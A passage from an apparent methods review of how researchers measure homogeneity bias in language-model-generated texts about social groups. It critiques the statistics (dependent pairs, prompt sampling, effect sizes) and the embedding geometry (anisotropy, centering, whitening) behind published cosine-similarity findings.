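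Stories about the more typical version were more alike, by 0.044 standard deviations for GPT-4o mini, 0.15 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.080 for Llama-3.2. For GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2, the effect appeared only for the women, at about 0.09 and 0.19 standard deviations respectively. For the men, there was almost no effect or a slight reverse effect.

The gender gaps were larger. Stories about women scored 0.63 higher than stories about men for GPT-4o mini and 0.40 higher for Llama-3.2. The study reports a gap of 0.15 for GPT-4 Turbo, but this looks like a copying mistake because the estimate and standard error are identical to those for facial features. In the study's statistical model that includes both gender and facial features, the gender gap is about 0.23.

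Lee and Jeon also print example pairs, whose raw cosines range from 0.12 to 0.97, a much wider range than that of the BERT examples. The highest-scoring pair consists of two nearly identical stories in which a woman named Maya starts a community garden. A second pair scores 0.65, although one story is about a Maya who collects forgotten stories in a quiet village and the other is about a Maya who dreams of painting. A third pair scores only 0.55, although its characters, Maya and Mira, both enjoy life's small moments in a bustling city. Judging by the printed openings, many readers would rank the third pair as more similar than the second. The shared first name may be raising the second pair's score.

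According to the caption, all the faces are of Black women, but the characters in the two least similar pairs are men. If the caption is right, the generator sometimes misclassified women as men, and such mistakes would make the stories about a group more varied for reasons unrelated to stereotyping. Lee and Jeon call the measure largely a black box because it does not show which features of the texts produce a score.

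### A race gap in the opposite direction

The clearest contrary result comes from the same research group's *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used photographs of 40 real people, ten for each combination of race (Black or White) and gender. Four generators wrote 50 stories per photograph about the person's typical day. The researchers applied three Sentence-BERT encoders and reported only the results on which at least two agreed.

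Stories about White Americans were more alike than stories about Black Americans for GPT-4 Turbo, BLIP-3 and Llama-3.2, by at least 0.15 standard deviations, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Ovis1.6 showed no significant race gap. The gender prediction held for all four generators, and stories were also more alike when survey participants had rated the faces as more typical of their gender.

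Faces more typical of their race had no such effect, except with Llama-3.2, which wrote slightly less similar stories about them. This result for race contrasts with that of an earlier study of GPT-4V, *More Distinctively Black and Feminine Faces Lead to Increased Stereotyping* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024).

| Cue for the group | Generator | Black minus White | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
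| Written label | gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Computer-generated face | GPT-4o mini (two default runs) | 0.25 and 0.16 | 0.43 and 0.43 |
| Photograph | GPT-4 Turbo, BLIP-3, Llama-3.2 | −0.15 or lower | 0.19 or higher |
| Photograph | Ovis1.6 | not significant | 0.19 or higher |

The race gap was far larger than the gender gap when groups were identified by written labels, but with images the gender gap was larger in Lee's default runs and more consistent across generators. The studies used different generators, encoders, prompts and cues, so it is impossible to tell which of these caused the difference in results. None of the generators is current.

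The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias may have unintentionally affected how race is portrayed. The choice of photographs could also have produced the reversal. With only ten people in each group, the White faces may by chance have resembled one another more in age, hair or expression, which would have made the stories more alike. Lee's computer-generated faces are better controlled for such differences because each Black face has a White counterpart with the same underlying features.

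The photograph study also shows how a stereotype can unexpectedly lower the similarity score. All four generators wrote about basketball more often for Black Americans than for White Americans. If a generator wrote the same kinds of stories about both groups, except that it occasionally made a Black character a basketball player, those stories would differ from the rest and lower the average similarity of the stories about Black people. Stories about Black people would then appear more varied, although the only difference between the groups would be a stereotype. In this study, the difference in basketball content was as small as about three percentage points for some generators, so it probably explains little of the reversal.

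### Indian and American writers

Researchers have also used the score to compare texts written by members of different groups, rather than texts generated about those groups. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to write unaided or to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

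Agarwal and colleagues used an OpenAI encoder to turn each of the 472 texts into a vector of 3,072 numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity for every pair of texts on the same topic whose writers came from the same country and had the same access to AI.

When participants wrote without AI, the Indian texts were slightly more alike than the American ones, by 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers call this effect negligible, but it is close to the gap of 0.18 between ChatGPT's texts about Hispanic and White Americans. Since no AI generated the Indian and American texts, the gap between them must come from the writers, the encoder or chance. The Indian participants may have shared more favorite dishes and festivals, or used a narrower range of English phrases. They were also 72% men, compared with 48% of the Americans.

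Agarwal and colleagues report that the suggestions made writing more alike within each country and led Indian participants to write more like Americans. The within-group score does not measure the second result, which concerns similarity between groups. GPT-4o's most common suggestions, which included "is pizza because" for the food question and "is christmas because" for the festival question, help explain both results. The 2026 paper *Default Lock-In* treats the shift toward Western norms as documented and offers an economic explanation based on unequal access to computing power.

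The cosine alone cannot show whether the suggestions changed the writers' ideas or only their phrasing. On average, GPT-4o's suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' texts and 42% in the Americans'. When one model writes about half of the text, its habitual phrasing can raise the similarity even if the writers keep their own ideas. Agarwal and colleagues also read the texts and found that Indian participants who used the suggestions described their own food and festivals in less cultural detail and from a more Western point of view.

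The experiment has an advantage over the studies of labels and faces because it randomly assigned who received suggestions. If an encoder tends to give Indian English higher scores than American English, this distorts the comparison between the two countries. It has much less effect on a comparison between Indians who received suggestions and Indians who did not, because both groups come from the same population.

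## How certain a difference between groups is

Lee and colleagues report a gap of 0.33 standard deviations between ChatGPT's texts about African and White Americans, with a standard error of 0.00065. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, and this one is more than 500 away. It is that far from zero because the researchers fitted their model to 12,974,000 cosines between pairs of texts as if each cosine were a separate piece of evidence, although ChatGPT wrote only 52,000 texts.

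### Pairs that share a text

The 500 texts from one prompt form 124,750 pairs, and each text appears in 499 of them. Suppose ChatGPT writes one story about a lighthouse keeper on Mars among hundreds about overcoming prejudice. All 499 pairs that include it will tend to have low cosines, and a model that treats pairs as independent counts this one chance event 499 times. Political scientists who study pairs of countries have the same problem. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) gives the example of a change of leader in one country, which may affect its relations with every other country in the data.

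How much this matters depends on how much the texts differ in typicality. A story close to the common theme has fairly high cosines with most of the others, and an odd story has low ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which deals with pairs of models rather than pairs of texts, splits the score of a pair into parts:

score of pair (*i*, *j*) = overall mean + *g*ᵢ + *g*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

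For texts, *g* is how typical a text is, and *e* is whatever is specific to the pair. Two pairs that share text *i* also share *g*ᵢ, so their scores tend to be high or low together.

The mean pairwise cosine H belongs to a family of averages that Hoeffding, in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, named U-statistics in 1948. Ferguson (2005), in *U-Statistics*, derives their variance. For an average over pairs it is

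Var(H) = [ σ₂² + 2(*n* − 2)σ₁² ] / [ *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 ]

where σ₂² is the variance of the individual cosines and σ₁² is the covariance between two pairs that share one text. The bottom of the fraction is the number of pairs. The factor 2(*n* − 2) is the number of other pairs that overlap with any given pair, *n* − 2 through each of its two texts. If σ₁² were zero, the formula would reduce to the variance of the cosines divided by the number of pairs, which is what an analysis of independent pairs assumes.

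For example, suppose the cosines have a variance of 1 and pairs that share a text have a correlation of 0.2. With 500 texts there are 124,750 pairs, and each shares a text with 996 others. The variance of the mean cosine is then (1 + 996 × 0.2) / 124,750 = 0.0016, so its standard error is about 0.04. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.0028, about a fourteenth of the correct value. The 124,750 pairs give about as much precision as 623 independent ones. If two groups of 500 texts were equally varied, a test that used the smaller standard error would still find a significant difference between them about 89% of the time.

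The correlation of 0.2 is invented, and the real value has to come from the data. It cannot exceed 0.5, because a shared text supplies only one of the two typicality terms in each score. At that limit, the variance of H is 2/*n* times the variance of the cosines. *Sharp upper and lower bounds on the variance of U-statistics* (Nikoo, Zhang and Leung, 2026) gives the same upper bound. The standard error for 500 texts is then 0.063 times the standard deviation of the cosines. Readers can use this limit as a rough check on published results. Ignoring the dependence between pairs can inflate a *t* value (the gap divided by its standard error) by a factor of at most √(*n* − 1), which is about 22 for 500 texts per prompt.

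The formula also explains why the pilot runs were unstable, which led Lee and colleagues to collect 500 texts per prompt. If the correlation is 0.2, the standard error for a single prompt is 0.31 with 10 texts and 0.09 with 100. Halving the error takes about four times as many texts, regardless of how many pairs they form.

### Better standard errors

One remedy is to resample whole texts, a form of the method known as the bootstrap:

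1. From the 500 texts about a group, draw 500 at random with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
2. Form all pairs of the drawn texts, but drop any pair that matches a text with itself, since its cosine is always 1.
3. Compute H, do the same for the other group, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The range containing the middle 95% of the differences is a confidence interval.

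Whenever the lighthouse keeper drops out of a sample, all its pairs drop out too, so the spread of the results reflects the dependence between pairs that share a member. *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023) recommends this procedure for data on pairs, but notes that the intervals are too wide if pairs sharing a member are not correlated. *Network Data* (2019) describes a similar method by Snijders and Borgatti for a simple mean over pairs, such as H, which replaces each self-pair with a randomly chosen real pair. According to *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023), this method gets the mean and variance right in large samples, but the "subsets" and "two-level" bootstraps do not. In 300 simulations with no true association, the intervals in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* wrongly excluded zero 3.0% of the time, slightly less often than the intended 5%.

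Another remedy is to permute the group labels. The researcher pools the two groups' texts from one prompt, shuffles the labels among them and recomputes the difference in H. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the observed one. The labels have to be shuffled over whole texts, because shuffling them over pairs would repeat the original mistake.

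Aronow and colleagues point out that permutation tests of this kind do not provide confidence intervals. The tests also assume that the texts about both groups come from the same pool, which is a stronger condition than the texts being equally varied. If a generator wrote only about doctors for one group and only about thieves for the other, each shuffled set would contain both topics and so would not resemble either group's texts. Resampling is better suited to studying homogeneity bias because it keeps each group's texts together.

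Researchers who want to keep a regression on pairs can use dyadic standard errors, which account for pairs that share a member. The usual robust formula uses the squared residual of each pair, where the residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Aronow and colleagues add the product of the residuals for every two pairs that share a member. When one odd story among 500 lowers all 499 of its scores, those products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In simulations with 20 to 150 units, standard errors that ignored the overlap were far too small, while the corrected ones became reliable at about 50 to 100 units. Five hundred texts are plenty by that standard, but the photograph study of GPT-4 Turbo and three other generators had only ten faces for each combination of race and gender.

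Researchers can test any of these methods by repeatedly splitting the texts about a single group into random halves and counting how often the method finds a difference between them. Liu and Shu ran a similar check on their time-series analysis of Reddit comments, using simulated data that contained no effect. Their test gave a false positive in 10–15% of runs instead of 5%.

### Prompts are a sample too

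Correcting for shared texts helps establish only whether the gap would reappear if ChatGPT wrote new texts from the same 104 prompts. A claim that ChatGPT portrays African Americans as more homogeneous is usually meant to cover other kinds of writing as well, and the sample for that claim is the 13 text formats.

Lee and colleagues gave each format its own baseline (a random intercept) but did not let the gap between groups vary by format (a random slope), because they did not expect it to vary. The standard error of the overall baseline is 0.16, about 250 times that of the race gap, although both come from the same 13 million cosines. Baselines vary across the 13 formats with a variance of 0.32, which gives a standard error of √(0.32 / 13), or 0.16. Because the model did not let the race gap vary by format, the gap's standard error shrank with the number of pairs.

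With random slopes, the standard error of the average gap would be at least roughly the standard deviation of the gap across formats divided by √13. The average gap would therefore be significant at the 5% level only if that standard deviation were less than about 1.65 times the average gap. Lee and colleagues do not report the gap for each format, but one of their follow-up studies suggests that the gap depends on the prompt's wording. When they added a sentence telling ChatGPT not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity, the gap fell from 0.33 to 0.15 for African Americans and from 0.31 to 0.16 for Asian Americans. For Hispanic Americans it rose from 0.18, the smallest of the three gaps, to 0.30, the largest.

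Using more prompt templates reduces the error that arises when the gap between groups varies from one template to another. That error is about a quarter as large with 200 templates as with 13. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 200 templates for stories about Black and White men and women, such as one about facing a moral dilemma and another about a power outage. Their 79,600 cosines correspond to one story per template for each of the four groups. Resampling templates, while keeping the four groups' stories from each template together, would account for both kinds of dependence. The result would still apply only to prompts like these, which all ask for a 30-word story about an eventful moment. The score also means something slightly different, because it compares stories written to different instructions.

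### Which published gaps are large enough

The table applies both checks to the founding study. The fourth column gives the reported *t* or *z* value divided by 22.3, the largest correction for shared texts. The last column gives the largest standard deviation that a gap could have across 13 formats and still be significant.

| Gap | Size | Reported *t* or *z* | After largest correction | Most it could vary between formats |
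|---|---|---|---|---|
| African minus White Americans | 0.33 | 509 | 22.8 | 0.55 |
| Asian minus White Americans | 0.31 | 479 | 21.4 | 0.51 |
| Hispanic minus White Americans | 0.18 | 275 | 12.3 | 0.30 |
| Women minus men, all groups | 0.037 | 79 | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| Women minus men, Hispanic Americans | 0.12 | 134 | 6.0 | 0.20 |
| Women minus men, Asian Americans | 0.013 | 14.5 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Women minus men, African Americans | 0.0099 | 10.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

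Scores for texts about Hispanic Americans varied more than those for the other groups, so their corrected values should be lower, about 9 for the race gap and 4 for the gender gap, both still well above 2.

The race gaps are therefore not due to chance in which texts ChatGPT wrote. They would probably also remain significant when averaged over formats, unless they vary considerably more between formats than they did when the instruction changed. The overall gender gap remains significant after the correction for shared texts, but modest variation between formats would make it insignificant. The gender gaps among African and Asian Americans, which the study reports as significant at *p* < .001, could easily be noise if the correlation between pairs is near 0.2.

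Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other encoder settings, but on the same texts. Any chance pattern in what ChatGPT wrote is therefore present in all seven analyses, and agreement between encoders does not rule it out as the source of a difference. The small gender gaps also vary by encoder. With three Sentence-BERT models, the gap among White Americans was 0.004, −0.035 and −0.040, all with *p* < .001.

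In another follow-up, ChatGPT wrote 100 stories per prompt about a chef cooking for a loved one. The *t* values for the three race gaps were 26, 34 and 69. Dividing them by √99 gives 2.6, 3.4 and 6.9, so these gaps also remain statistically significant, but the result applies only to stories on this topic.

The gaps in the 200-template study, where the divisor is about 14, are closer to the threshold of two standard errors. The race gap stays above it for DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and a version of Phi-4, and the gender gap does for every generator except Phi-4. The race gap for GPT-4 Turbo, the reversed race gap for Chocolatine-Fusion 14B and the reversed gender gap for Phi-4 fall below it. The two reversed gaps are the study's only exceptions to the expected pattern, and they may be noise. Since all four groups had the same templates, the true errors are probably smaller than this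 rough correction implies, but calculating them would require the original cosines.

Differences in the studies of faces are harder for outside readers to judge, because each face contributes many stories and there are few faces. The race gap differed between Lee's two default runs of GPT-4o mini by far more than the reported standard error would predict, even though both runs used the same 60 faces, and new faces would add further variation. To judge whether the reversed race gap in the photograph study extends beyond the people photographed, one would need to resample the faces.

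### What a gap of 0.04 or 0.33 means

With enough texts, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. In the founding study, a gap of 0.04 standard deviations is roughly 0.001 in raw cosine. With a gap that size, a random pair of texts about women would be more alike than a random pair about men about 51% of the time. A gap of 0.33 standard deviations is roughly 0.01 in raw cosine, and the pair about women would be more alike about 59% of the time.

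These numbers can also be interpreted as the amount of outright repetition that would produce them. Stories about White American men had an average cosine of about 0.87 in the printed sample. If a share *p* of them became copies of a single typical story, *p*² of the pairs would rise to 1, and the average would rise by about 0.13*p*². Repetition in about 28% of the stories would produce the gap of 0.33, and repetition in about 10% would produce the gap of 0.04. These figures are only illustrations, since a slight increase in the similarity of every pair would have the same effect on the average. They do suggest that a reader can notice a difference of 0.01 in cosine if it comes from a cluster of near-identical stories.

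The standard deviation is an awkward unit because it depends on the encoder. When all-mpnet-base-v2 replaces BERT on the same texts, the gap for African Americans grows from 0.33 to 0.49 standard deviations, and the gap for Hispanic Americans from 0.18 to 0.44. Which of two studies has the larger gap can also depend on whether the gaps are given in raw cosine or in standard deviations. GPT-4o mini's race gap in the 200-template study is 0.025 in raw cosine, more than double the founding study's 0.01. But the cosines in the 200-template study have a standard deviation of 0.12, so its standardized gap is only 0.21, smaller than the founding study's.

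The size of a standardized gap also depends on which texts the researcher pools. Lee and colleagues divided by the standard deviation across all 13 formats, and much of that spread comes from differences between formats. Dividing by the spread within a format instead raises the race gap from 0.33 to 0.40 with BERT and from 0.49 to 0.69 with all-mpnet-base-v2. Adding a few unusual formats would have made the standardized gap smaller even if ChatGPT wrote about race in the same way.

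The size of a difference in standard deviations also depends on whether researchers score texts or pairs of texts. Liu and Shu reanalyzed 293 stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers saw a story idea from a language model before writing. Depending on the encoder, seeing an idea made stories more alike by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations when Liu and Shu scored each story by its similarity to the others, and by 0.58 to 1.03 when they scored pairs of the same stories.

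## Why unrelated texts can score as alike

Liu and Shu averaged the cosines of random pairs of comments from their Reddit corpus. The average was 0.924 with the DeBERTa encoder, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet, the encoder from Lee's study of sampling settings. The comments came from two political forums, so random pairs shared some subject matter, but all three encoders processed the same comments. A cosine of 0.92 therefore suggests very similar comments under mpnet but is about average for a random pair under DeBERTa.

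The random-pair baseline is the mean cosine between texts drawn at random from the whole corpus. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a high H comes from the texts or from the encoder.

### Vectors crowded into a cone

If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, random pairs would have an average cosine of about 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, tested this for the vectors that BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo produce for words in sentences. The average was above 0 in almost every layer. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last layer, where the vectors for any two words point in almost the same direction. Researchers call this crowding of vectors into a narrow cone anisotropy.

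Ethayarajh gives an example of how a high cosine can mislead. If the vectors of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, context seems to hardly matter. But if the vectors of random words average 0.99, that one word's vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words.

A baseline is informative only if it comes from the same encoder and layer, and from similar texts. For BERT, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found a baseline of 0.821 on Wikipedia text, while Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found 0.549 on sentences from seven standard test sets. ChatGPT's stories about White American men averaged about 0.87 in the printed sample, roughly 0.05 above the first baseline and 0.32 above the second. Both baselines may be inapplicable, because Lee and colleagues used BERT's second-to-last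 layer, which in Ethayarajh's data was much more crowded than the last.

Cosine can still be useful when the baseline is high. Parupudi measured how strongly the cosines of 19 encoders correlated with human labels, such as ratings of how similar two sentences are. The strength of the correlation depended on whether a few dimensions (positions in the embedding's list of numbers) held much of the variance.

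| Encoder | Random-pair cosine | Variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| BERT | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| mpnet | 0.016 | 0.3% |

The nine encoders with more than 1% of their variance in one dimension had an average correlation of 0.324 with the human labels, while the other ten averaged 0.602. E5-large is among those ten, although its baseline is higher than BERT's. Its vectors all point in a similar direction, but they are well spread around it.

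### Single dimensions that dominate the cosine

A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so researchers can calculate how much each dimension contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for random pairs of words and word pieces from Wikipedia. In BERT's second-to-last layer, the average cosine was 0.506, and one of the 768 dimensions contributed 88% of it. They called these "rogue dimensions".

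A dimension that adds the same amount to every cosine does not affect comparisons between them. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore checked whether the rogue dimension also affected which pairs scored high, by deleting it and recomputing the cosines. The new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so this one dimension had largely determined which pairs looked similar.

Rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. Although they dominated the cosine, deleting them hardly changed the word predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. These results concern single tokens. An encoder that averages all the tokens in a text evens out some of this variation, so the effect on whole texts may be weaker.

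### How crowding can reverse a comparison

Suppose every embedding in a group has a share *a* of its squared length on one direction common to the whole corpus. The remaining share, 1 − *a*, lies on directions that reflect what the individual text says, and *r* is the average cosine between texts computed from that remainder alone. The two parts are perpendicular, so their contributions to a dot product simply add up:

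H = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

For a group with *a* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.2, H is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.92. For a group with *a* = 0.85 and *r* = 0.4, H is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.91. The second group has more uniform content but a lower score.

If both groups had *a* = 0.90, their scores would be 0.92 and 0.94. Crowding that affects both groups equally shrinks the 0.2 gap in content to a 0.02 gap in scores, but it keeps the groups in the right order. The order is wrong only when *a* differs between the groups, and small differences are enough. In the first group, raising *a* by 0.01 adds 0.008 to H, compared with 0.001 for the same increase in *r*.

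Ethayarajh corrected for crowding by subtracting the baseline from each score. This makes a score's level easier to interpret, but it can't correct a comparison between groups, because it subtracts the same number from both groups' scores.

The gap between ChatGPT's texts about African and White Americans is roughly 0.01 in raw cosine. When *r* is 0.2, a difference of 0.0125 in *a* would produce a gap that large even if both sets of texts were equally varied in content. Text length could cause such a difference, since longer texts tend to lie closer to the common direction.

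Vocabulary may also distort cosine scores. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's cosines with expert judgments of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For the most frequent tenth of the words, experts judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but only 25% were classified that way using a cosine cutoff. The vectors of frequent words also spread over a larger region. Zhou and colleagues studied individual words, not texts about social groups, but their result is a reason to doubt that an encoder distorts all texts equally.

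The crowding of BERT's embeddings probably doesn't fully explain the race gaps in ChatGPT's texts, because Lee and colleagues also found those gaps with mpnet, which has a much lower baseline similarity.

### Which directions carry the score

For a large set of texts, H is nearly the squared length of the mean vector *m*. By Pythagoras' theorem, that squared length is a sum of squares along perpendicular directions, so H can be split up in the same way. Liu and Shu took as the first direction, *v*₁, the one that holds most of the embeddings' squared length across the corpus. The second holds most of what is left, and so on. The exact split is

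H = Σ [ *n*(*m* · *v*ₖ)² − *w*ₖ ] / (*n* − 1), summing over all directions *k*

where *w*ₖ is the average squared length of the set's embeddings along direction *k*. Subtracting it removes the pairing of each text with itself.

| Encoder | Random-pair cosine | Squared length on the first direction | Share of H from the first direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 92.5% | 99.9% |
| BGE | 0.520 | 52.5% | 99.4% |
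| mpnet | 0.111 | 12.6% | 94.4% |

The third column corresponds to *a* in the toy case and nearly matches the baseline for each encoder. With DeBERTa, most of what distinguishes one comment from another has to fit into the remaining 7.5% of the squared length.

The first direction's share of H is higher than its share of squared length because nearly all texts have the same sign along it. Along most other directions, some texts have positive values and others negative ones, so the values largely cancel and contribute little to the mean vector.

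A share of 99% does not prove that H is an artifact. H measures the length of a mean vector, and the first direction usually lies close to the corpus mean, so the share will be high for almost any corpus whose texts have something in common. It is 94.4% even for mpnet, whose scores barely respond to text length. The common direction may also carry meaning, such as the shared topic in a corpus of political comments.

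Decomposing the difference in similarity between groups is more informative than decomposing the level. Liu and Shu did this for the DeBERTa result in which similarity rose more among right-wing than left-wing users after December 2022. The first direction accounted for 0.0065 of the 0.0089 difference, and the next four together accounted for 0.0022. They then found that the first direction's monthly contribution to H had a correlation of 0.78 with comment length. Researchers could apply the same procedure to two social groups. If most of the gap came from the first direction, they could read the texts that lie furthest along it to see what they have in common.

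### Centering, removing directions and whitening

Centering means subtracting the corpus mean vector from every embedding. Researchers usually then scale each vector to length 1, so that dot products are cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centering brought the cosines of most models closer to human judgments of word similarity. It did not help much in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions varied so much that they still dominated the cosine. Centering and then dividing each dimension by its standard deviation gave the most consistent improvement.

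Centering also doesn't always remove an unwanted influence. After Liu and Shu centered the DeBERTa embeddings, the leading direction still accounted for 56% of H, and the next four together accounted for 29%. Both contributions were still strongly correlated with comment length (0.84 and 0.83).

A stronger correction is to delete the leading directions. Mu and Viswanath (2017) proposed this in *All-but-the-Top* for older embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. They subtracted the mean and then removed about one direction per hundred dimensions, which would be seven or eight for BERT. The leading directions largely encoded how common a word was. Without them, cosines agreed better with human judgments in 13 of 14 comparisons.

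Parupudi tested the method on sentence encoders. For the nine crowded encoders, removing the top ten directions raised the average correlation with human labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Measures that use only the rank order of the dimensions had beaten cosine on these encoders. This removal eliminated 87% of the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine, while removing ten random directions eliminated 10%, so the benefit came from the particular directions removed. For the ten well-spread encoders, the correlation fell by 0.014, apparently because their leading directions carried meaning.

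An improvement in the average correlation doesn't guarantee a stable result in a particular study. When Liu and Shu removed only the first DeBERTa direction, their estimate of the political difference was 15.1 standard deviations when the baseline started in 2019 and −2.3 when it started in 2021.

Whitening adjusts all directions at once. It replaces each embedding *x* with

*z* = Σ^(−1/2) (*x* − *μ*)

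where *μ* is the corpus mean and Σ here is the covariance matrix, a table of how the dimensions vary together. The formula shrinks directions along which the texts vary a lot and stretches those along which they vary little, until the variance is the same in every direction. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applies a closely related transformation to sentence embeddings.

In Ono and colleagues' data, whitening lowered BERT's random-pair cosine from 0.821 to 0.002 and GPT-2's from 0.997 to 0.001. They then repeated ten standard versions of the Word Embedding Association Test with seven encoders. After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests of racial bias. GPT-2's raw vectors linked weapons with pleasant words more strongly than they linked musical instruments with pleasant words, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening,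 the effect size was 1.05, which matches the direction of people's associations. These changes indicate that crowding can hide a bias as well as exaggerate one.

Whitening can also make an encoder's embeddings worse. It raised the correlation between BERT's similarity scores and human ratings for words, but lowered it from 0.633 to 0.578 for sentences. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that whitening improved BERT's sentence scores, so the result depends on the setup. The same study found no benefit for SimCSE and worse results for ChatGPT's embeddings. *SimCSE* (2021) describes a training method that pushes the embeddings of unrelated sentences apart, which already reduces crowding. In an encoder trained this way, the directions along which texts vary most may best capture meaning, and whitening reduces their weight.

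### A real effect that changes sign

The rescaling that follows centering can reverse a real difference. The clearest case comes from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), in which 293 people in the United Kingdom were asked to write an eight-sentence adventure story set on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned participants to write unaided, with the option of requesting one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or with the option of requesting up to five.

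Doshi and Hauser encoded the stories with an OpenAI model and computed the cosine similarity between each story and the average of the others in its condition. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores in the unaided condition spanned 8.1 points.

The effect of one idea equals 0.56 standard deviations of the unaided stories' scores. Liu and Shu also found that the AI-assisted stories were more alike when they used the raw vectors from each of their three encoders. But after they centered the vectors on the mean of all the stories and rescaled them, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the unaided ones, by 0.39 standard deviations with BGE, 0.23 with mpnet and 0.30 with DeBERTa.

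The explanation is that about two thirds of the stories came from the two AI conditions, so the overall mean was closer to those stories. Subtracting the mean left them with short vectors. A story with a short vector differs little from the average story, and that small difference may be mostly incidental detail. Rescaling all vectors to the same length makes that small difference count as much as the large differences among unaided stories.

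An invented example with simple numbers shows the reversal. Let *d* be the squared distance of a group's stories from the overall mean, the same for every story in the group, and let *c* be their average cosine after centering. The average squared distance between two stories is then 2*d*(1 − *c*), and because H is 1 minus half of that,

H = 1 − *d*(1 − *c*)

| Stories | Share of corpus | *d* | Raw H | Centered and rescaled (*c*) |
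|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | Two thirds | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Unaided | One third | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.2 |

The AI-assisted stories are clearly more alike than the unaided ones by raw H, and the average squared distance between them is 0.36, compared with 0.64 for the unaided stories. After centering and rescaling, the AI-assisted stories look more varied than the unaided ones. The rescaled cosine leaves out *d*, the quantity in which the two groups differ most.

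The same thing could happen in a study of social groups. In the founding study, three quarters of the texts are about African, Asian or Hispanic Americans. If those texts resemble one another, the corpus mean lies closer to them than to the texts about White Americans. Centering and rescaling would then make the texts about these three groups look more varied, and the race gap could shrink or change sign even if it were real. The result would also depend on which groups the researcher included, because adding a group moves the mean.

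Centering each group on its own mean would not solve this, because the vectors in each group would then sum to zero, which removes the quantity that H measures.

### Distance to the group centroid

Liu and Shu recommend measures that need no rescaling, such as the squared distance from each text to the centroid of its own group. Centering cannot change this distance, because it subtracts the same vector from the text and from the centroid:

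(*x* − *μ*) − (*m* − *μ*) = *x* − *m*

In the example above, the average squared distance to the centroid is 0.18 for the AI-assisted stories and 0.32 for the unaided ones, so the AI-assisted stories still count as more alike. By the same measure, the real stories written with access to one AI idea were more alike by 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations, depending on the encoder.

Centroid distance avoids the reversal, but it doesn't correct for crowding. For a large group, the average distance is 1 − H. In the toy case with the common direction, the two groups would have average distances of 0.08 and 0.09, and the group with the more uniform content would still look more varied.

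When one group's texts are closer to the corpus average, raw H and centroid distance therefore count that closeness as homogeneity, while the centered and rescaled cosine discards it. The right measure depends on why the texts are close to the average. The closeness is part of what a researcher wants to measure if all the stories about a group follow the most conventional plot, but not if it arises only because the stories are longer.

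Both explanations have some support in the story experiment. Writers who could request one AI idea produced stories 4.3 points closer to the AI ideas on the 100-point scale, which suggests that they borrowed content. But the AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer. After controlling for length, Liu and Shu still found a rise in similarity of 0.21 standard deviations with DeBERTa, though the evidence is weaker (*p* = 0.06). They advise researchers whose centered and uncentered results have opposite signs to report both and investigate the cause before choosing between them.

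## Choosing the encoder, the layer and the pooling

Before centering or whitening vectors, a researcher has to choose the encoder, the layer to take vectors from, and a way of combining the vectors of a text's tokens into one. These choices can change the result for the same texts. In the founding study, ChatGPT's texts about White women look either more alike or less alike than its texts about White men, depending on the encoder.

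### Training on missing words

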